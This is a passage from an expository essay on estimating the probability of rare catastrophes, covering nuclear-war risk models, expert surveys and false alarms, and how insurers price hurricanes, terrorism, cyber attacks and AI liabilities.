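An old objection to all these methods is that a detailed story makes an event seem more likely, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although its scenario was only one of the ways relations could break off.

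The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar effect when he took political experts through scenario exercises. The experts judged so many possible futures plausible that their probabilities added up to well over 100%. So the objection is correct about probabilities. But the fault-tree experiment shows that people underestimate the probability of anything left off the list, and planners can't assume the two errors cancel.

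They can limit the inflation by estimating the total before they write any stories. Suppose the managers of the waterworks put the chance of a serious contamination at 2% a year, then write eight non-overlapping stories and give each a 1% chance. The stories add up to 8%, so the managers must either cut the average to 0.25% or explain what they have learned that justifies a higher total. Having one group write the stories and another judge them, as *Dark Speculation* proposes, should also help, provided the judges are less alarmed than the writers.

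As with military alerts, a cheap precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely danger, so overestimating the probability does the most harm when the precaution is expensive. Building a second waterworks for $200 million to protect against a contamination that would cost $1 billion makes sense only if the chance of contamination is above 1 in 5, and a city council that hears a good story could easily believe the chance is that high.

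## How strategists reasoned about nuclear war

When the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, Japan had none. Planners could therefore learn little from that war about one in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Such a war became possible once the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Much of the early thinking about it came from RAND, a research institute in California that worked for the US Air Force.

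### Bombers on the ground

In 1951 RAND began a study for the Air Staff of how American bombers would fare under atomic attack. The mathematician Albert Wohlstetter led the study. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared bases by their distance from the bombers' targets, the best points of entry into Soviet defences, their supplies, and the places from which Soviet forces could attack them. A base close to the Soviet Union saved fuel, but Soviet bombers might reach it before the American bombers had taken off.

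Suppose the same money buys 1,000 bombers at foreign bases near their targets but only 700 in the United States, because those need costly refuelling. If a surprise attack destroys 80% of the overseas force and 30% of the US-based force, 200 overseas bombers survive, compared with 490 in the United States. Wohlstetter's team recommended keeping the bombers at home and using foreign bases mainly for short refuelling stops, and the Air Force largely agreed.

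The study assumed that Soviet forces might attack without warning, but it did not estimate how likely this was. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) then warned that the defences planned for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against long-range missiles. Work like this helped persuade the United States to put its own missiles in underground silos and submarines, so that enough would survive an attack to strike back.

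### Threats that leave something to chance

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), early strategists used it to work out when a country might gain from a nuclear strike or from keeping an agreement. Thomas Schelling applied it to the problem that a government's threat to start a nuclear war over one city is hard to believe, because the government would destroy itself too.

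In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can take a step, such as sending troops into a disputed city, that might lead to a war neither side wants. If the opponent values the city at 1 unit and would lose 100 units in a war, it should give way once the chance of war exceeds 1%. But the opponent can also raise the risk, so the crisis becomes a contest over who will tolerate more risk. The threat works only if the danger is real, so the risk adds up over repeated crises. A government that wins ten such contests, each with a 2% chance of war, has run about an 18% risk of war in total.

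Schelling assumed that leaders could judge these risks and read each other's signals. He also argued that two countries might each attack simply because they feared the other was about to. Each therefore had a reason to want the other's weapons to be safe from a first strike, an idea that became central to arms control. He was among those who suggested the direct line between Washington and Moscow that the two governments set up in 1963.

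### Kahn's scenarios

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, thought that people who refused to imagine a nuclear war could not prepare for one. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he listed possible outcomes for the United States, from 2 million deaths and a year of economic recovery to 160 million deaths and a century of recovery. He concluded that shelters and other preparations could make an enormous difference to the outcome. President John F. Kennedy expanded the shelter programme in 1961, though public support soon faded. Kahn's recovery times assumed that survivors would cooperate and that farming could continue, and he wrote two decades before the research on nuclear winter.

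In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn described a ladder of 44 steps from a minor crisis to all-out war. More than half of them come after the first serious use of nuclear weapons, because he thought leaders could still stop at many points. In 1967 NATO adopted a related strategy called flexible response, which gave its leaders options between surrender and all-out war. Kahn's ladder is useful only if both sides recognise the same steps. An American president might intend one small nuclear strike as a limited warning, but the Soviet leadership might take it for the start of a full attack.

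### War games

A war game can test that assumption, at least on players. In June 1983, American officials played Proud Prophet, a secret game that used the country's actual war plans. Paul Bracken, who took part, describes it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The American team tried limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviet team to stop, but the Soviet team responded with a massive attack, and about half a billion people died in the game. Bracken reports that officials then dropped several ideas about fighting a limited nuclear war.

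Proud Prophet was only one game, and Americans played the Soviet leaders. By contrast, in games that Schelling ran for officials during the Berlin crisis of 1961, players were reluctant to start even a conventional war. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, likewise found that players in Cold War games usually avoided nuclear weapons. Proud Prophet was good evidence that a plan could fail in a way the planners had not expected. The share of games that end in nuclear war is much weaker evidence about the chance of a real one, because designers often choose scenarios that force players to consider using nuclear weapons.

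### What the models assumed about people

Critics thought the strategists' precise models hid guesses about how people would behave. The British physicist Patrick Blackett objected in 1961 that American analysts assumed Soviet leaders would attack whenever the arithmetic favoured it, however many of their own people might die. Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that the numbers made political opinions look like science. Estimates of the enemy's forces could also be badly wrong. American officials had feared the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by late 1961 they knew it had only a handful.

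Vietnam provided a partial test of the bargaining models. From 1965 the United States bombed North Vietnam in gradual steps, partly to convince its leaders that they would suffer more by fighting on than by giving in, but they kept fighting.

The strategists replied that anyone planning a defence has to make assumptions, and that modelling makes those assumptions visible to critics. Wohlstetter also thought that critics read too much into his conclusions. In RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, he told one critic that he had considered "only one of the functions of overseas bases", their support for the deterrent force.

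This defence works well for the basing study. Officers could check its distances and flight times, and protecting the bombers made sense whether Soviet leaders were reckless or merely frightened. It works less well for Kahn's ladder, which depends on an assumption about how two leaders would understand each other in the middle of a nuclear war. Critics can dispute that assumption because it is written down, but they cannot test it.

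### Multiplying crises by escalation

None of these methods gives a probability of nuclear war. By the rule of three, the 81 years since 1945 rule out only annual risks above about 3.7%. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University best known for his work on cryptography, tried to get a closer estimate by dividing the path to war into steps. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, considered only crises over Cuba:

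| Step | Estimate | Annual probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis | 3 in 50 years | 6% |
| The event leads to a crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

The first two rows come from history, although Hellman had to judge which events to count. He chose three. The American deployment of missiles in Turkey helped provoke the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but President Ronald Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba and a dispute over missile defences in eastern Europe did not lead to crises.

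For the third row, Hellman started with the opinions of people who were in the White House in 1962. Kennedy put the odds of war between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 in 100. Using Bundy's figure in the third row would cut the annual chance of nuclear use to 0.02%, a fiftieth of the highest estimate. Hellman gave Bundy's figure little weight because Bundy did not know at the time that Soviet forces had short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba to repel an invasion.

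In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman puts the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year, arguing that 10% is too high and 0.1% too low. At 10% a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for the 66 years he counts would have been about 1 in 1,000. At 0.1%, civilisation could expect to last roughly 1,000 years under present policies, but it would face about 15 crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

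The argument against 10% is sound, but the one against 0.1% depends on how dangerous each crisis is. If each crisis has a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 does. With Bundy's 1%, the chance is 14%. The number of crises is also uncertain, because one crisis in 66 years is compatible with a rate anywhere from one every 12 years to one every 2,600.

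Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that means the annual risk rose from about 1% to 17%. Even at 17%, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the first four years of the war in Ukraine was about 48%, so the fact that none occurred does not refute his estimate.

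### A fault tree for false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to model one route to war, in which an American or Russian leader mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. When one kind of American sensor detects a possible missile, operators hold a conference to check it. If a second kind of sensor also detects it, they hold a more serious conference. They bring in the president only if they then have high confidence in the warning, and the president may have just minutes to decide.

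Barrett and his co-authors estimated the yearly chance of a nuclear launch prompted by a false alarm. They multiplied the rate of false alarms by the chance that one would reach a leader and the chance that the leader would fire. They allowed for crises, when a warning from one kind of sensor might be enough. Their average estimate was 2% a year and their median 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never fire on a false alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3%.

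That 0.9% is close to Hellman's 1%, but the agreement is weak support for either figure, since the model's crisis rate came from Hellman. There is also almost no evidence about the last step. The three authors knew of only one false alarm that had led a national leader to consider firing. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin decided not to launch. For steps like this, the authors used Laplace's uniform prior. After one alarm without a launch, his rule gives a 1 in 3 chance that a leader would fire at the next, a number that comes mostly from the prior and very little from the record.

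The prior also keeps the estimated risk from falling in proportion, as it should, when false alarms become rarer. With fewer harmless alarms in the record, the model assigns each remaining alarm a higher chance of reaching a leader, which cancels part of the benefit.

As with reactor studies, the model is more useful for comparing precautions than for estimating the total risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the model's median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. Barrett and his co-authors advise readers to rely more on ranges and trends than on particular values.

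### Asking experts

Governments use such estimates. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops at Kherson, there was a 50% chance that President Vladimir Putin would order a nuclear strike. Researchers have also surveyed experts about longer periods. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, list earlier surveys alongside their own:

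| Year | Experts | Event | Median | Implied annual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | 79 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022 | 12 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 110 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |

We can't read a trend from the table because the events differ so much in severity. We also can't judge the forecasts by what has happened since, because even if the 2005 median was right, there was an 80% chance that the ten years would pass without an attack.

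In the 2024 survey, the middle half of the experts gave answers between 1% and 18.5%. The median answer was 1% among 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on political questions, and 10% among members of the public. The superforecasters earned their record on questions whose answers soon became known, so nobody knows how far their skill extends to a rare event decades away.

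*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of 447 strategists and forecasters, in which 22% expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, down from 48% a year earlier. Neither figure is a probability of nuclear use, because if every respondent had put the chance at 30%, all of them could reasonably have said they did not expect it.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 experts estimated how particular crises might escalate. In one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on an American state differed by a factor of 10²⁰. If that crisis started over every second, we would expect an attack after about 11 seconds by one expert's estimate and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

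Part of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion. The experts also disagreed about which steps would most likely lead to all-out war. On average, each expert put about 70% to 75% of the risk on a single sequence, but in every crisis the group named at least five different sequences as the most likely.

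The experts agreed more closely on how early the opponent might put its nuclear forces on alert. Their estimates implied that if it did so, there was a 40% to 45% chance that the alert would come before the crisis had killed another 100 people. Carnegie therefore suggests more work on preventing early alerts. Few of the experts' proposals matched the steps that mattered most in their estimates, and they probably recommended what they would have recommended anyway.

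### Cuba and the false alarms

The Cuban missile crisis is the main evidence about how close the superpowers came to nuclear war. Hellman lists several dangerous events on 27 October 1962 alone:

- American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one of the crew, the captain ordered the torpedo armed before another officer talked him out of using it.
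- An American U-2 spy plane got lost and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles.
- A Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack the launch site if this happened, but he decided to wait.

Other close calls began with faulty warnings. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a huge Soviet missile attack because a training program had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and ended the alert within minutes.

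On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

### Luck or good safeguards

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories against the American military's handling of nuclear weapons. One was that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology safely through training and backup systems. The other, Charles Perrow's, was that in complicated, tightly connected systems small failures will sometimes combine into a disaster whatever the managers do. Sagan found so many close calls that he thought Perrow's theory fitted better and that luck had played a part in avoiding disaster.

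Two of his cases come from the Cuban missile crisis. A guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing a fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at several bases. At a base in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots hurried to fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. A few days later, a radar that commanders had added for extra warning caused a false alarm. Its operators were running a test tape when a satellite came into view, and they reported a missile heading from Cuba towards Florida.

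Bruno Tertrais (2017), a French defence analyst, disagrees in *"On the Brink"—Really?*. He argues that most of these events were much less dangerous than people now claim, and that none ended in nuclear war because leaders were cautious and procedures were sound. On this reading, the 1979 alarm was a success, because the check against other sensors was there to catch that kind of error. The Wisconsin case is harder to explain this way, since the man in the car was not part of any planned procedure. Petrov's case combined a planned radar check with his own guess about what an attack would look like.

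The American alarm figures that Barrett and colleagues used allow a rough test of Tertrais's argument. Between 1977 and 1983, there were 999 first conferences but only six of the more serious conferences, so the first check stopped more than 99% of alarms. None of the six alarms went on to the president, but with so few cases, the chance that the next one would do so could still be as high as 39%, the same limit as for Columbia's six harmless foam losses. The record therefore supports Tertrais on the first check but doesn't yet settle the argument about the later ones.

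More evidence could help, but NORAD has published no such figures since the mid-1980s. If its safeguards have improved, a longer series should show fewer alarms reaching the second stage, and old causes should not recur. If Sagan is right, new kinds of failure should keep appearing, and several safeguards should fail together more often than their separate failure rates imply. Commanders could also run drills in which officers do not know the alarm is false, and Russian records might show what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

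### Whether each year is a new coin flip

Hellman compares each year to the toss of a coin that has always landed on the safe side. He knows the risk varies, and thinks the worst month of 1962 probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He still uses a constant annual rate because nobody knows when the next crisis will come. At 1% a year, a child born now would have a 57% chance of experiencing a nuclear war within 85 years.

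That calculation assumes we know the coin's bias. But the system may be either fragile or robust, and it may stay that way for decades. Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war is 2% if the system is fragile and 0.01% if it is robust, and that the two were equally likely in 1945. After 81 years without one, the chance that the system is fragile has fallen from 50% to 16%, and the average annual risk from 1% to 0.34%.

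The link between years also changes the long-term forecast. Someone who treats each year as an independent 0.34% chance of war gets a 29% chance of war in the next century. The correct figure in this example is 15%, because every year without a war is further evidence that the system is robust. But if the system is fragile, the chance of war in that century is 87%, so finding and fixing the weakness would be very valuable.

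Calm years are less reassuring if a weakness matters only in a severe crisis, because they barely test it. A command system might, for example, break down only when both sides are on high alert. Hellman counts one major crisis since 1955. At the 95% confidence level, surviving one crisis rules out only a chance of war above 95% in the next.

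## Insuring losses that have never occurred

An insurer has to turn its estimate of a rare event into a price, and it loses money if the estimate is too low. To set that price, according to Kunreuther's *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage* (1998), the insurer must be able to estimate how often the event will happen and how much it will cost, and to set a premium for each type of customer. Even then, it will offer a policy only if enough people will pay a price that covers its costs.

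House fires meet these conditions easily. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses worth $100,000 each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year. The insurer should expect about 100 fires, which would cost $10 million, or $100 per house. If the fires are independent, about 95% of years will have between 80 and 120, so a premium of $130 will nearly always cover the claims.

Now suppose the houses stand on one stretch of coast, and a hurricane with the same 1 in 1,000 chance would destroy them all. The expected cost is still $100 per house, but the insurer would owe $10 billion all at once. At $130 per house, it would need about 770 years to save that much. It would probably also have no past claims from which to estimate the probability. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, can take part of such a loss and spread it across many countries, but they also need an estimate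 of the probability.

The second condition also becomes harder to meet, because insurers normally use past claims to tell which customers are riskier, and a loss that has never occurred has produced no claims. Suppose half the customers have a 10% chance of losing $100 and half have a 30% chance. An insurer who can't tell them apart might charge everyone $20, the average expected loss. If the safer half find this too expensive and leave, the insurer can expect to lose $10 on each remaining policy.

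### From simulated storms to a price

Actuaries usually set property premiums from three to six years of claims, according to Collins and Lowe, in *A Macro Validation Dataset for U.S. Hurricane Models*. For wind damage, the advice before 1992 was to use 30 years. But a 30-year record has a 74% chance of containing no 100-year storm. A catastrophe model replaces the missing claims with simulated ones, in four steps:

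1. Modellers create a large set of possible hurricanes with different paths, sizes and strengths, and assign each an annual probability based on storms recorded since 1871.
2. For each storm, the model estimates the wind speed at every insured building.
3. Engineers' damage estimates convert the wind speed into a repair cost, which depends on how the building was constructed.
4. The model applies the terms of each policy, such as the deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer pays.

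A hypothetical insurer covers 5,000 coastal houses worth $200,000 each, with a deductible of $10,000 per house. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that each storm damages every house equally, so the deductibles always reduce the insurer's loss by $50 million, and that no year has two storms.

| Simulated event | Annual probability | Damage | Insured loss | Probability × loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
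|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe storm, direct hit | 0.4% | $650m | $600m | $2.4m | 0.4% |
| Severe storm, 40 miles away | 1% | $250m | $200m | $2.0m | 1.4% |
| Moderate storm, direct hit | 2% | $150m | $100m | $2.0m | 3.4% |
| Moderate storm, 40 miles away | 4% | $60m | $10m | $0.4m | 7.4% |

The fifth column adds up to an average annual loss of $6.8 million, or $1,360 per house, before the insurer's expenses and profit. The last column is a running total of the probabilities from the top down. Plotting that total against the size of the loss gives the exceedance probability curve, which shows how likely losses are to pass any given amount in a year. A real model has thousands of events, so its curve is smooth.

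Insurers often summarise the curve by a probable maximum loss, the amount that losses have only a 1% chance of exceeding. Here it is $200 million, because the chance of a larger loss is 0.4%. An insurer with $250 million in reserve could cover that loss, but a direct hit by a severe storm would bankrupt it. If the true chance of that hit were 0.8%, the average annual loss would rise by 35%, but the probable maximum loss would not change.

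The probabilities in the first step are the weakest part. Collins and Lowe cite an estimate that an error in the damage step might make the expected loss wrong by 20%, while an error in estimating how often storms come ashore might make it wrong by 200%.

### Hurricane Andrew

Before August 1992, many weather experts thought that the worst possible American hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion, according to *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998). Applied Insurance Research (AIR), a small modelling company, used its model to estimate that a major hurricane striking Miami would cost over $30 billion, but few people in the industry believed it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016).

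On 24 August Hurricane Andrew came ashore about 20 miles south of central Miami. Within hours AIR told its clients that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, while the industry's early guesses were around $5 billion. AIR's founder, Karen Clark, remembers one underwriter at Lloyd's of London asking, "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base, how much can it be?" (Clark, in *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*). Insured losses eventually came to $15.5 billion.

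Nine insurers failed as a direct result, and a tenth failed because it had to help pay their claims. In early 1993, 39 insurers planned to cancel or not renew 844,433 policies in Florida.

Since 1900, only three hurricanes besides Andrew are known to have reached the American mainland at Category 5, the highest rating, according to Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026). But Andrew's strength was only part of the reason for the cost. Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew’s Message to Insurers*, compared it with Hurricane Hugo, which had cost insurers about $4 billion three years earlier. She wrote when meteorologists still rated Andrew as Category 4, and she probably understated its winds by putting them at nearly the same speed as Hugo's. But she was right that the Miami area had almost four times as many people as the Charleston area, where Hugo struck. Florida had also had few hurricanes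 in the previous two decades, while developers were filling its coast with houses. Insurers who looked only at recent claims were therefore setting prices based on a period with few hurricanes and fewer houses on the coast, and many had stopped tracking how much property they insured there.

Hurricane Andrew led the industry to buy catastrophe models. Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for AIR, credit the models with helping insurers through the severe hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, when only three very small Florida companies failed. Higher premiums and larger reserves must have helped too.

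AIR's success with Andrew supports only part of its model. The company made its $13 billion estimate after the storm had landed, when it already knew the path and strength. The estimate therefore tested the calculations for wind, damage and policy terms. It did not test the probabilities, and one hurricane cannot show whether such storms hit Miami every 30 years or every 300.

### Terrorism after September 2001

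Before September 2001, standard commercial policies in the United States covered terrorism, according to Hemenway (2026) in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. Underwriters had neither charged for the risk nor excluded it, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*. The 11 September attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion. Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of this and then began to exclude terrorism from their contracts. This caused difficulties for property developers, because banks often refuse to lend on a large building without terrorism cover.

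In 2002, modelling companies released terrorism models with much the same structure as their hurricane models. Engineers could calculate the damage a two-tonne truck bomb would do to a particular street, but nobody had a record they could use to estimate how often such bombs would go off. The companies relied on former intelligence and military officials to judge the likely targets, weapons and frequency.

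An adversary also reacts to precautions, unlike a hurricane. Suppose two office towers each have a 1% annual chance of a successful attack, and new barriers would stop 90% of attacks on the first. If the attackers did not react, the combined risk would fall from 2% to 1.1%. But if they switch to the second tower, its risk doubles and the combined risk stays at 2%. An insurer cannot price coverage for either building without a theory of what the attackers want and what they know. Risk Management Solutions (RMS) used game theory to model attackers who move to less protected targets.

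In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which made the government a reinsurer. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. If the Treasury certifies an attack and total insured losses pass $200 million, each insurer first pays claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining claims. An insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $2 billion in claims would pay $560 million, and the government would pay $1.44 billion. If total losses pass $100 billion in a year, neither the insurers nor the government have to pay for the excess.

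A government can insure against an attack more easily than an insurer can, because it can borrow after the attack and recover the money later through a surcharge on policies, whereas an insurer needs the capital beforehand. The government also has secret intelligence about the threat, and its security and foreign policies affect the size of the threat. Congress charges nothing in advance for the reinsurance, so it never had to agree on the probability of an attack. The programme works without an agreed probability, but businesses' premiums leave out the part of the risk that the government carries.

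The programme is authorised until the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*), and the Senate approved its own version on 28 September 2026 without a recorded objection. Both bills would add seven years, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). At the end of September, insurers were still pressing Congress to agree on a single bill.

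### The price of not knowing the probability

Insurers tend to charge more when experts disagree about a probability, a kind of uncertainty economists call ambiguity. Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and their colleagues asked underwriters to price earthquake cover for a factory. In one version, experts agreed on both the probability and the cost of the damage. In another, they disagreed widely about the probability and gave only a range for the cost. Average premiums were 1.43 to 1.77 times as high in the second version. The survey covered 896 underwriters, but these ratios come from only 54 responses.

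Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested two kinds of ambiguity on 80 American insurance professionals. Participants priced cover for houses that would each suffer $100,000 of damage in a flood, hurricane or fire. Some heard that two modelling firms both put the annual probability at 1%. Others heard that both firms gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or that one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the agreed 1% estimate, average one-year premiums were 25% higher with the shared range and 30% higher with the conflicting estimates.

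Much of that increase may not come from a dislike of ambiguity. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who gave the two figures equal weight would charge 25% more anyway. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this and still found a difference, but they set the average loss at $1,125 when their own figures give $1,250. However, median premiums rose by 50% or more, which suggests that many participants charged extra for the ambiguity itself.

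Participants also charged more for conflicting estimates than for a shared range when the hazard was a hurricane or a flood, but those differences could easily have been due to chance. They charged less for conflicting estimates when the hazard was a fire, and that difference was statistically significant.

Some actuaries explicitly raise the premium when a probability is ambiguous. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) quote the notes of an actuary who had to price a 35% chance of losing $100,000. When the probability was well established, the actuary charged the expected loss of $35,000. When it was ambiguous, the actuary multiplied that figure by 1.25, wrote "Conf factor" beside the calculation, and charged $43,750.

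Even an insurer that doesn't mind risk can have good reason to charge extra when a probability is uncertain, because an error in the probability affects every policy at once. Suppose it insures 1,000 houses against fire, and the fires are independent. If the annual probability is known to be 1%, the chance of 20 or more claims is about 1 in 300. If the probability is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%, that chance is more than 1 in 4. Selling more policies reduces the effect of bad luck but not of a mistaken probability. An insurer that wants to keep its chance of bankruptcy below a fixed limit therefore needs more capital, and has to charge for it.

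Managers have personal reasons too. A bankruptcy can end an underwriter's career, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies.

### Disaster scenarios and downward counterfactuals

Insurers can also check their exposure without probabilities. Lloyd's is a market in which groups of investors called syndicates share large risks. Since 1995 it has required syndicates to estimate what they would lose in each of several Realistic Disaster Scenarios, such as a hurricane hitting Miami, an earthquake in California or a two-tonne bomb in Manhattan. Lloyd's can then see whether many syndicates have insured property on the same streets or rely on the same reinsurers.

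Churney and Ma warn that any fixed list can omit a storm that could cost just as much as those on it. An underwriter who knows the list can also reduce the losses from the listed events and take more risk elsewhere. Lloyd's partly deals with this by having syndicates add their own scenarios.

Gordon Woo, who designs catastrophe models at RMS, proposed a way to find more scenarios in the historical record. He asks how a past disaster could have gone worse, whereas people usually ask how it could have gone better. Psychologists call the imagined worse outcome a downward counterfactual. The analyst changes one detail at a time, such as the hour, the wind direction or the place, and recalculates the loss. Nuclear analysts do something similar when they score precursors.

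AIR Worldwide's *Twenty Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact* (2017) estimated that the same storm on the same track would have cost insurers $56 billion at 2017 values, and more than $138 billion if it had come ashore 8 miles further north.

Suppose a hurricane as strong as Andrew reaches southern Florida once every 50 years on average. Half of these storms follow Andrew's track and cost $56 billion, a quarter land 8 miles further north and cost $138 billion, and a quarter cross the almost empty Everglades and cost $10 billion. The chance of a $138 billion loss is then 1 in 200 a year, although no such loss is in the record. The average cost per storm is $65 billion. An analyst who left out the Everglades track and assigned its probability to Andrew's track would get $76.5 billion. Downward counterfactuals, which are ways a past event could have been worse, are therefore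 better for finding extreme losses than for calculating averages.

The method requires a past event as a starting point. It can model how a near-miss could have become a catastrophe, but it is little help with a hazard that has not yet produced even a near-miss.

### Cyber attacks and AI

Insurers protect themselves against hurricanes by covering property in many places. That works less well for computers, because companies on every continent may run the same software. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

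NotPetya also showed that insurers had been covering a risk they had not priced. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers refused to pay, citing the policies' exclusion for acts of war. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion did not apply to the attack. By then, Lloyd's had told its syndicates to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies.

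In 2023 Lloyd's published a scenario in which an attack on the world's payment systems costs the economy $3.5 trillion over five years, more than 200 times the yearly premiums for cyber insurance worldwide. Insurance would cover only a small part of the loss, but even a twentieth of the loss would be about ten times those premiums.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from business policies, much as they did with terrorism after September 2001. Many of these policies had neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. In January 2026 the data company Verisk made available standard wording that insurers can use to exclude generative AI claims from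 general liability policies.

An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. As with cyber attacks, one widely used product could cause failures at many otherwise unrelated companies.

These exclusions are weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects large losses or because it has no idea what to expect. Some companies do sell cover for smaller failures. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's that pays when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such failures may soon be common enough for insurers to count them.

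Several writers want governments to intervene in the case of catastrophes. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance and letting courts award extra damages after a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. Cristian Trout has proposed that the state insure developers against the largest losses and charge each a fee based on surveys of experts. *Dark Speculation* proposes having underwriters price written catastrophe stories, which would produce estimates of a similar kind.

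Nuclear power offers a precedent for compulsory AI insurance. Since 1957 American law has required reactor owners to carry private insurance. The owners must also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. In return, the law limits their liability to that amount. The industry obtained cover, and victims have a guaranteed source of money. But when an owner's liability stops at $16 billion, the threat of claims gives it no more reason to prevent a $200 billion accident than a $16 billion one. Compulsory AI insurance would leave the same gap in incentives above whatever limit the law set.

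### What a premium can show

Insurance premiums reflect the risk of car accidents well, but for catastrophes they can be far too high or too low for the risk. People who favour compulsory insurance often argue that premiums would show how risky an activity is, because competing insurers have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately.

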